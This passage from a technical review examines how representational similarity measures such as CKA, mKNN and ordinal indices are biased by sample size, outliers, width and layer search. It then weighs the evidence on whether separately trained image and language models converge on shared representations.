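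The number of voxels in a brain region could also affect its CKA score. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, which responds to faces, had 112. By the formula, random data of these two sizes would score about 0.76 and 0.37 against a very wide random layer. A researcher using ordinary CKA might therefore conclude that a network resembles the primary visual cortex more, only because that region has more voxels.

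The average of ordinary CKA over all possible shuffles offers a simpler explanation for its high scores on shuffled recordings than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that it responds to a general pattern in brain activity. This average equals √(r₁ × r₂) / (n − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the layers' participation ratios. A layer's participation ratio is the squared sum of its variances divided by the sum of their squares, and it estimates how many directions the activity effectively fills. The ratio is 25/17, or 1.47, for both X and Y, so with four photographs the average CKA is 0.49. Shuffling leaves the ratio unchanged, so shuffled recordings have the same chance level as the real ones, whether or not their activity looks like a brain's.

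Procrustes distance has a larger bias of the same kind. NBS adds up the singular values of XᵀY, which are never negative, so chance correlations can't cancel. For two unrelated random layers with 1,024 neurons each and 1,024 inputs, ordinary CKA is 0.50 but NBS is about 0.75, and the angular distance is 41 degrees instead of nearly 90. When inputs greatly outnumber neurons, the chance level of NBS for two layers of p neurons and n inputs is about 0.85 × √(p/n). Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 72 inputs per neuron, compared with nine for CKA. Real layers usually need fewer because their activity varies along fewer directions than they have neurons. Deleting the diagonal doesn't remove the bias, since NBS isn't a sum over the entries of a table. Pospisil and colleagues have proposed an estimator for shape distances that reduces the bias but increases the variance.

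### Few recorded neurons

Brain recordings usually cover a small share of a region's neurons, which lowers similarity scores. Kang and colleagues model the recorded activity as N random weighted sums of the whole population's activity. The sample's Gram matrix equals the population's on average, and so CKA's numerator is also correct on average. But random errors increase the Gram matrix's norm, which is in the denominator. If the other network is fully known, the measured CKA is roughly the true CKA divided by √(1 + (r + 1)/N), where r is the population's participation ratio. With r = 30, a recording of 30 neurons gives about 70% of the true score, and a recording of 300 gives about 95%.

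Sampling blurs weak directions much more than strong ones. If one direction has a large enough variance, the leading direction in the sample stays close to it. If its variance is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, the direction mixes with the others and becomes hardly recognisable.

Recording only a few neurons can reverse a ranking of models. Kang and colleagues built an artificial brain and two models, with 200 inputs. The first model shared the brain's three strongest directions, and the second shared the next three more closely, so the second had the higher SVCCA score when all neurons were included. With 30 recorded neurons, the second model's score fell more, and the first model ranked higher.

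Their correction works backwards from the sample:

1. Assume that the population's variances fall off as a power law, and find the rate of decay that best explains the observed variances.
2. From that rate, compute how much each observed direction should overlap with each true one.
3. Find the overlaps between the true directions and the model's that best reproduce the observed overlaps, keeping each between 0 and 1.

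In an artificial test where the true score was 1, the corrected score came close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. Kang and colleagues also applied the method to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in the visual area V2 of monkeys. The corrected scores were consistently higher than the raw ones, and some models with low raw scores moved up. But the true scores for these recordings are unknown, so we can't tell from these results whether the correction is accurate. The correction also depends on the power law, recovers only the strongest directions, and assumes that averaging over repeated trials has already removed most of the measurement noise.

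A study with few images and few recorded neurons has both problems. Debiasing removes the similarity that comes from the diagonal, but it doesn't restore the similarity that the unrecorded neurons would have added.

### Noisy or scarce training data

The training set is a sample as well, and two networks trained on different samples may differ for that reason alone. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked this out for pairs of two-layer linear networks. Each pair learned the same rule from separate data with random noise in the targets. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. After training, the correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers learned is

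SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1 and rises to 0.83 at α = 2. The interpolation threshold is at α = 1, where the network is just flexible enough to fit every training example, including the noise. Less noise makes the networks more alike on both sides of this threshold. The derivation assumes the two training sets vary along the same directions, but simulations that did not guarantee this matched its results.

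Umar and Laio found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Networks trained with fewer random labels were more alike, and similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold. They measured how well closeness in one layer predicts closeness in the other, so the curve for CKA might look different. In the linear networks with more examples than dimensions, pairs trained at different noise levels reached the same error on new data but differed in similarity. A low score between two networks can therefore come from noisy labels or from an amount of data near the interpolation threshold, and equal accuracy doesn't rule this out.

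### One input can outweigh thousands

Even a large and balanced set of probe inputs can give a misleading CKA if a few of them have extreme activations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy of itself in which they moved some inputs' activations a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

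ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s × √r

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average activation vector, s is the average squared length over all inputs, and r is again the participation ratio. The original layer is centred. The reason is that a large enough shift creates a new strongest direction in the copy, which only separates the moved inputs from the rest. CKA then measures how much of the original layer's activity lies along that one split.

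Moving a single input is the extreme case. After centring, it amounts to moving all the other inputs the opposite way, so ρ is 1/n. Suppose 10,000 inputs have activations of typical length 1 and a participation ratio of 25, and we move only one input, in a direction that no other activation uses. The CKA between the layer and its copy is 0.999 when c is 10, 0.20 when c is 100 and 0.003 when c is 1,000. NBS falls less, to 0.71 when c is 100.

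The theorem also covers moving a whole class. If a flat boundary separates the cats from the dogs, we can slide all the dogs parallel to it. Every dog stays on the same side and at the same distance from the boundary, so the same linear classifier works as before, but CKA can drop sharply. The shift doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

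Davari and colleagues also optimised networks to make CKA high or low without significantly changing what the networks did. Klabunde and colleagues report that the scores between several layers could even be chosen in advance. CKA is therefore unreliable evidence when somebody has trained a network with the score in mind. The theorem covers only the linear kernel, but the experiments suggested that many of the same problems occur with an RBF kernel.

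An activation 100 times longer than the rest does change a layer's geometry, so it is fair for CKA to reflect it if researchers use the score only to describe geometry. But they often use it to say what networks have learned. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests an alternative, LFM similarity, on changes that keep the classes linearly separable. As the changes grew, CKA kept falling, while LFM similarity dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78. LFM similarity was steadier, but it was still well below 1 even though a linear classifier could separate the classes equally well in both layers.

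### The block pattern in large networks

Extreme activations also arise on their own. A plot of the CKA between every pair of layers in a very deep or wide network often shows a large square of high scores covering many consecutive layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported this block pattern and found that it occurs when one principal direction accounts for most of the variance in those layers. In that case, the sum over pairs of directions in the CKA formula reduces to a single term, the squared inner product of the two layers' leading directions, and the rest of the activity barely affects the score.

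Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that direction to a small group of images. In a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, most images had small values along it, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. To test whether the colour was responsible, the researchers filled whole images with the colour of a single corner pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the original photographs did, while solid white ones did not. The reverse was true in the second network.

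Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison made the block disappear in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. These images also explain why the layers inside a block look so different between seeds. The same blue images dominate every layer of one network, which raises CKA within it, but white images dominate the other network, which lowers CKA between the two.

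The block does reflect how strongly these images activate the layers. But it shows little about how the layers process most of the images, so a block alone isn't good evidence that the later layers are redundant. Kornblith and colleagues had more evidence for their overly deep network because they also trained a classifier on each layer.

Changes to training can remove or weaken the block. Nguyen and colleagues penalised any layer whose leading direction accounted for more than 20% of its variance. This eliminated the block without harming accuracy and made networks from different seeds more alike. Randomly altering the colours of training images also weakened the block. They studied networks that were large for their training sets, so the finding may not carry over to language models trained on far more varied data.

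### Similarity that was already in the inputs

Two networks can also score highly because both preserve similarities between the inputs. A wide linear layer with random weights roughly preserves the inner products between its inputs, so two such layers can have a CKA near 1 before any training. A high score between trained networks may also partly reflect similarities between the inputs.

Cui and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022, known as deconfounding, which removes this shared part by regression. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

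1. Compute a centred Gram matrix M from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels of the images.
2. Find the multiple of M that comes closest to the first layer's Gram matrix K, and subtract it. Do the same for the second layer's Gram matrix L.
3. Compute the cosine between the two remainders.

Suppose the images' pixels differ mainly in whether the background is light or dark, and let s be that pattern across the images. One network's layer is [3s, a] and another's is [3s, b], where a and b are patterns the networks learned, and s, a and b are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. Ordinary CKA between the layers is 81/82, or about 0.99. Subtracting the multiple of M removes s from both similarity tables and leaves aaᵀ and bbᵀ, whose cosine, the corrected score, is 0. If both networks had learned a, ordinary CKA would rise only from 0.99 to 1, while the corrected score would rise from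 0 to 1.

The correction is appropriate only if whatever resembles the inputs is uninteresting. If all the animals in a dataset stand on grass, the pixels partly separate animals from vehicles, and the regression will remove part of what the networks learned about animals. The result also depends on the measure of input similarity. The remainders can have negative eigenvalues, in which case they can't be the Gram matrices of any layer.

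### Which inputs, and how to group them

None of these corrections can determine which inputs belong in the comparison. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026), Khaous and Wisniewski argue that this choice matters more than the choice of measure. They used vowels because the right arrangement of these inputs is known independently. Phoneticians can place every vowel on a plane using two resonances of the vocal tract, which they compute directly from the recording. They compared 27 representations, including those of trained speech models, with this plane in 15 languages. Each row of their matrices was a vowel category, averaged over many recordings.

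The gap between pretrained models and simple acoustic features that involve no learning was 0.0545. Two random sets of five English vowels gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005. When the draws were restricted to sets as spread out as those of real languages, the difference between sets was still about twice the size of the gap between models and acoustic features.

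Choices that look like routine data cleaning also affected the scores. Researchers often discard very short vowels, and raising the cut-off from 0 to 100 milliseconds narrowed the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03.

The paper's results on rankings are weaker than its title suggests. The rankings of the 16 trained and acoustic representations from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, whereas the rankings from two measures, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance, correlated at only 0.64 in English. With sets of five vowels, the first correlation fell to 0.31. The choice of vowels changed the size of the gap more than the choice of measure did, but it changed the ranking more only when there were few vowels. The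 widest range of sets was available only in English. When every row is a single image, how to group inputs isn't an issue, but which images to include always is.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on the others. The consistency depended mainly on the models' training objective. Relative similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were more consistent across datasets than those among classifiers or models trained on images with captions. Architecture and size seemed to matter much less.

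Pairs with middling average scores varied most between datasets, while pairs with very high or very low averages were stable. This is partly because a pair that averages 0.98 on a scale ending at 1 has little room to vary. Still, most of the interesting comparisons fall in the middle. The researchers also found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, but the score could still differ on satellite photographs or medical scans.

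### Checking a score

These results suggest a short series of checks before reading anything into a score:

1. Use debiased CKA, and compute it again after shuffling one network's rows. If the score hardly falls, stop there.
2. Repeat the calculation on random halves of the inputs. If the halves disagree, collect more inputs.
3. Remove the 1% of inputs with the longest activations, then the 10%. If the score changes a lot, report it with and without them and look at what those inputs have in common.
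4. Score untrained copies of the same networks, and subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs explain. If the untrained copies score about as high, the original score isn't evidence of learning.
5. When only some neurons are available, take equally small random samples from a fully known network and compare them with the whole network. The shortfall from 1 gives a rough idea of how much the missing neurons cost.
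6. When comparing training methods, match the amount of data and the quality of the labels, and train several seeds of each.
7. Try other reasonable sets of inputs and other ways of grouping them. List the set and the rule for including inputs, and claim only the rankings that hold across them.

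## Do separately trained large models converge on one representation?

Most of the comparisons so far involved networks trained on the same kind of data, but in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when their data, objectives and architectures differ. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, so a model that captures enough of either should arrange the things in it in much the same way. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the world on a wall.

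Under the hypothesis, representations should become more alike as models grow larger and more capable. Whether researchers find this trend depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare an image model with a language model by giving photographs to the first and matching captions to the second. Each photograph and its caption count as one probe input.

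Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment (mKNN) compares the k inputs closest to a given input in one model with the k closest in the other. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all inputs.

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
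| horse | 3 | 6 | dog, cat | car, truck | 0 |
| car | 8 | 8 | truck, horse | truck, horse | 2 |
| truck | 10.5 | 9.5 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The models share eight of ten neighbours with k = 2 and four of five with k = 1, so the score is 0.8 in both cases. But randomly paired captions would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs (here five). This chance score is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 1, so 0.8 is further above chance with one neighbour than with two.

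The score ignores how far away the neighbours are and their order within the list. Huh and colleagues consider this an advantage over CKA, which depends on the relation between every pair of inputs, because the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. So although they had an argument for their measure, they had also seen the result of using CKA.

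"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" defines centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), which combines CKA with mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. Like CKA, it multiplies the two models' centred Gram matrices entry by entry and sums the products, but it includes a pair of inputs only if the second is among the k nearest neighbours of the first in both models. It then divides the sum by the geometric mean of the sums obtained by comparing each model with itself. For A and B with k = 2, CKNNA is 0.75. As k approaches the number of inputs, the score approaches ordinary CKA, so changing k shows whether a trend depends on near neighbours or on all pairs of inputs. In the comparison of image and language models, the trend was clear for small k and less conclusive for large k.

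### The evidence in 2024

The first experiment compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks they could solve, and found that models in the more capable groups were more alike. Most of the 78 were small ResNets trained on different datasets, many of them synthetic, so the result may be partly due to networks trained on unrealistic images failing in different ways.

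The second experiment compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with image transformers, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The score for each pair of models was the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among the image models, CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, scored highest, and training them further on image classification lowered their scores. Language models more similar to DINOv2, an image model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

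The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that the models shared about 16% of their neighbours. This is far above the 0.01 or so that random pairing would give for any one pair of layers, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Earlier evidence for convergence was also mixed. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes one comparison in which supervised and self-supervised image networks had very similar intermediate layers but different final ones. In another, convolutional networks and transformers differed in early layers but became similar in later ones. Comparisons that keep only the best-matching pair of layers hide such differences.

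### Correcting for width and for searching across layers

Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models could appear more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

Greater width usually raises the chance level of CKA when there are few probe inputs. The experiment had 1,024 inputs, and the models' widths ranged from about a fifth of that number to eight times that number. The chance level of mKNN depends only on k and the number of inputs, so width doesn't affect it.

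The other is depth, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. The highest score tends to rise with the number of scores, even if all are due to chance. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 pairs, while comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the limit is about a quarter higher for the deeper models.

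Their correction applies the whole procedure, including the search over layers, to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Take the 95th percentile of all the highest scores, including the original one, as the threshold.
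4. Subtract the threshold from the original score and divide by one minus the threshold. Set negative results to zero.

If the original score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. A perfect score remains 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result would still favour deeper models. In tests on random data with no shared structure, the full correction kept scores near zero at every width and depth, and it could still detect a shared signal when the researchers added one.

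Gröger and colleagues then repeated the image–caption comparison with 204 pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

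SVCCA also lost its apparent trend. Similarly, in comparisons of videos with text, calibrated CKA showed no trend, while mKNN rose with the language models' capability as long as the video model was large enough.

The Aristotelian representation hypothesis is that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods but not on the same global arrangement of the inputs. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same global geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. The data support shared neighbourhoods better than they support the absence of a global trend, because the correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much weaker than before but not zero.

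Gröger and colleagues also argue that models share neighbours but not the distances to them, because CKA with a narrow RBF kernel showed no similarity after calibration. This test may not be very sensitive, because a narrow enough kernel brings both the original and the shuffled scores close to 1, so there is little difference between them for calibration to detect.

### Separating order from distance

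mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical values. If the trend disappears only for CKA, either difference could be the cause.

One way to separate them is to compare the order of distances over the whole dataset. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, define two scores for this:

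- The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of comparisons of the form "is the horse closer to the dog than to the car?" that have the same answer in both models.
- The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) uses four different inputs, as in "is the cat closer to the dog than the car is to the truck?"

For the five inputs above, A and B match on 26 of 30 triplet comparisons and 13 of 15 quadruplet comparisons, so both scores are 0.87. The four triplets on which they differ all compare the horse's distance to an animal with its distance to a vehicle.

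If ties are rare, unrelated layers score about 0.5 on either index, regardless of their width or the number of inputs. Arbitrarily changing 10 of 1,000 inputs moves the TSI by at most 0.03, whereas a single extreme input can bring CKA close to zero. Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, the TSI is 1 exactly when mKNN is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2. A perfect mKNN for one value of k is weaker evidence because it ignores the order of the k nearest neighbours and all inputs beyond them.

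*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested order and distance at both scales, using a different pair of measures. The local measure is mKNN. The global measure is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the shortest total length. Neither measure requires the lengths of the links to match.

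After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. concluded that the models' representations converge in global structure as well as in local neighbourhoods.

They then added distances without changing the links. They scaled each model's distances by their 90th percentile and multiplied each shared link by a weight,

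exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

where a smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps a weight of 0.39. With τ = 0.01, even a 1% difference lowers the weight to 0.37. The table shows how much of the original scores remained.

| τ | mKNN | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

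A stricter test has to give lower scores, so the drop alone isn't evidence against shared geometry. The trend with model size also weakened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models, and again when they replaced Euclidean distances with distances that account for the local shape of the data.

However, the 85.6% that remained at τ = 1 suggests that the lengths of shared links typically differ by roughly 15% to 20%. The evidence against nearly exact agreement on distances is therefore strong, but the evidence against approximate agreement is much weaker.

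### The same order with a different CKA

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. It ranks criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Exact agreement on all distances is the strongest, followed by agreement on the order of all distances. The ranking then splits into two branches, one for neighbour lists and one for spanning trees. A pair of models can pass a criterion on one branch and fail one on the other, or pass both and fail a stronger one.

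Two models can agree on the order of all distances and still differ in CKA. Suppose a third model, C, has a neuron with the same values as A's, plus five more neurons, each with an activation of 10 for a different input and 0 for the others. Any two inputs differ on exactly two of the extra neurons, so every squared distance is 200 more in C than in A, and the order of the distances stays the same.

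| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN, k = 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| TSI | 0.87 | 1 |
| QSI | 0.87 | 1 |
| Shared spanning-tree links | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.73 |

C is more similar to A than B is by the measures based on order, but less similar by CKA. If the extra neurons became stronger, the CKA between A and C would fall towards 0.5. With 1,024 inputs arranged along a line, it would fall towards 0.03, although every comparison of distances would still give the same result. Debiased CKA would remain at 1 in this case, because the extra neurons change only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, but other changes that preserve order can lower it.

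Soares and colleagues cite a result that, with enough points and under suitable conditions, the order of the distances determines a representation up to rotation and uniform scaling. The result concerns points that fill out a space of fixed dimension, so it doesn't conflict with this example, where C adds a new dimension for every input.

A and B also get a perfect spanning-tree score, although the horse has moved from the animals to the vehicles. Both models place the five inputs in the same order along the line, so their trees have the same links. With real models, a shared tree is often weak evidence of shared global structure, because every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the tree links that image and language models shared. The models shared more of the other links than expected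 by chance, but no trend with model size was established. This greatly weakens You and colleagues' case for global convergence and explains why their two scores were so closely correlated.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it rises with the effective dimensionality of their activity. After a search over layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that matched best.

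Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.30 for a small language model and 0.40 for a large one, and the highest chance level among the layers is 0.05 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one. Calibrating with these chance levels as thresholds lowers the scores to 0.26 and 0.20, so the trend reverses. But the large model's best pair might have a chance level of only 0.10. If the researchers had chosen that pair in advance, its calibrated score would be 0.33 and the trend would remain.

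In LLaMA-1, a family released in four sizes, calibration similarly changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the trend kept its sign after calibration. The disappearance of the CKA trend is therefore no longer good evidence against global convergence, though this result doesn't establish convergence either, since a fixed layer may not be the right one to compare.

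The number of inputs also affects the score. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested mKNN on much larger sets and, according to Shi and colleagues, found that the score collapsed unless k grew with the number of inputs. It concluded that models share only coarse structure. But with k fixed at ten, the neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs and the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test examines much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues kept k at a fixed share of the inputs, the score stayed nearly stable. The two results are compatible if image and language models agree on which inputs are broadly similar but not on which are nearly identical.

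### Would good models have to converge?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find the best representation if one exists, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. They also derive an exact result for contrastive learning, where a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs.

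Suppose a cat appears in 10% of all scenes but in 50% of those with a sofa, which makes it five times as common there as in scenes overall. The best solution gives the representations of cat and sofa an inner product equal to the logarithm of this ratio (log 5 ≈ 1.6) plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption, these ratios are the same for images and captions. The image and caption models therefore learn the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant.

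Real images and captions don't meet this condition. A photograph of a solar eclipse contains details that its caption leaves out, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The result also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues show that a second contrastive objective in effect yields the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In their finite model, a learner trained with this objective turns a squared distance D into 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)), where t is a temperature setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The distances keep their order, so with enough data the neighbour lists and spanning trees match exactly, but CKA stays below 1.

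Training models on the same objective may not be enough to make their representations converge. Shi and colleagues prove that two linear autoencoders, trained by idealised gradient descent from independent random weights, almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and that more data doesn't fix this. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes the difference as the training sets grow. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in these simple models, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

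*Contravariance Theory* makes the stronger claim that hard tasks can force networks to share individual neurons. Its first theorem assumes that, at two neighbouring layers, the activations of two networks before the nonlinearity are related by a linear map plus a constant. When a ReLU neuron's input crosses zero, it produces a kink in the next layer's response. For the next layers to remain linearly related, these kinks must occur at the same inputs in both networks, so each neuron that produces one must have a counterpart in the other network, up to scaling.

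The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning those whose inputs cross zero and that affect the next layer. If a layer has d neurons and no solution can do the task with fewer than m used neurons, at least m/d of the neurons have counterparts. For a layer of 512 neurons, this guarantees counterparts for 78% of neurons if the task requires 400 of them, but only 5% if it requires 25. A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, a linear relation at the last layer implies linear relations, and therefore shared neurons, at all earlier layers.

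These assumptions are hard to satisfy for large models trained separately. The theorem applies to networks with similar layered designs and the same inputs, while image and language models differ in both inputs and task. Large networks also usually have more neurons than they need, so m/d may be small. The low rates of matching neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds fit this explanation, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody knows m for predicting text.

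### Shared neighbourhoods, geometry or features

The best-supported claim is that image and language models increasingly share neighbourhoods. The trend remains after calibration and appears in videos as well as photographs. How much they share is harder to judge, because a score of 1 may be unrealistic when captions omit so much of each image. Huh and colleagues shortened detailed captions to different lengths and found that longer captions gave higher scores. A score of 0.16 may therefore partly reflect sparse captions, though this experiment doesn't establish the highest achievable score.

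The evidence on whether separately trained models share a global geometry is inconclusive. Models don't agree closely on the numerical distances between inputs, and different training objectives can explain why. A weaker claim, that the broad arrangement of inputs becomes more similar as models get larger, has been neither clearly supported nor convincingly refuted. Testing it would require a measure with the same chance level at every layer, such as debiased CKA or the TSI, computed at layers chosen in advance and on more than three families of language models.

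A claim about shared features needs different evidence, since two models can give inputs the same neighbours without having any matching neurons, and sparse autoencoders often find different features even in the same model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a layer's activation space that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. It does the same for each class in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned these directions between image and language models.

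The experiment also tested whether the directions have the same effect. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only language model, rotated it and added it to the representation of one image region inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object the model reported in that region and nowhere else. Because the direction affected the second model's output, this is stronger evidence of a shared function than a similarity score alone. But the second model also learned from text, so this part of the result doesn't show that training on images alone would lead to the same directions. The rotation also aligns directions for words, not the arrangement of the inputs, so the result can't settle the dispute over CKA.
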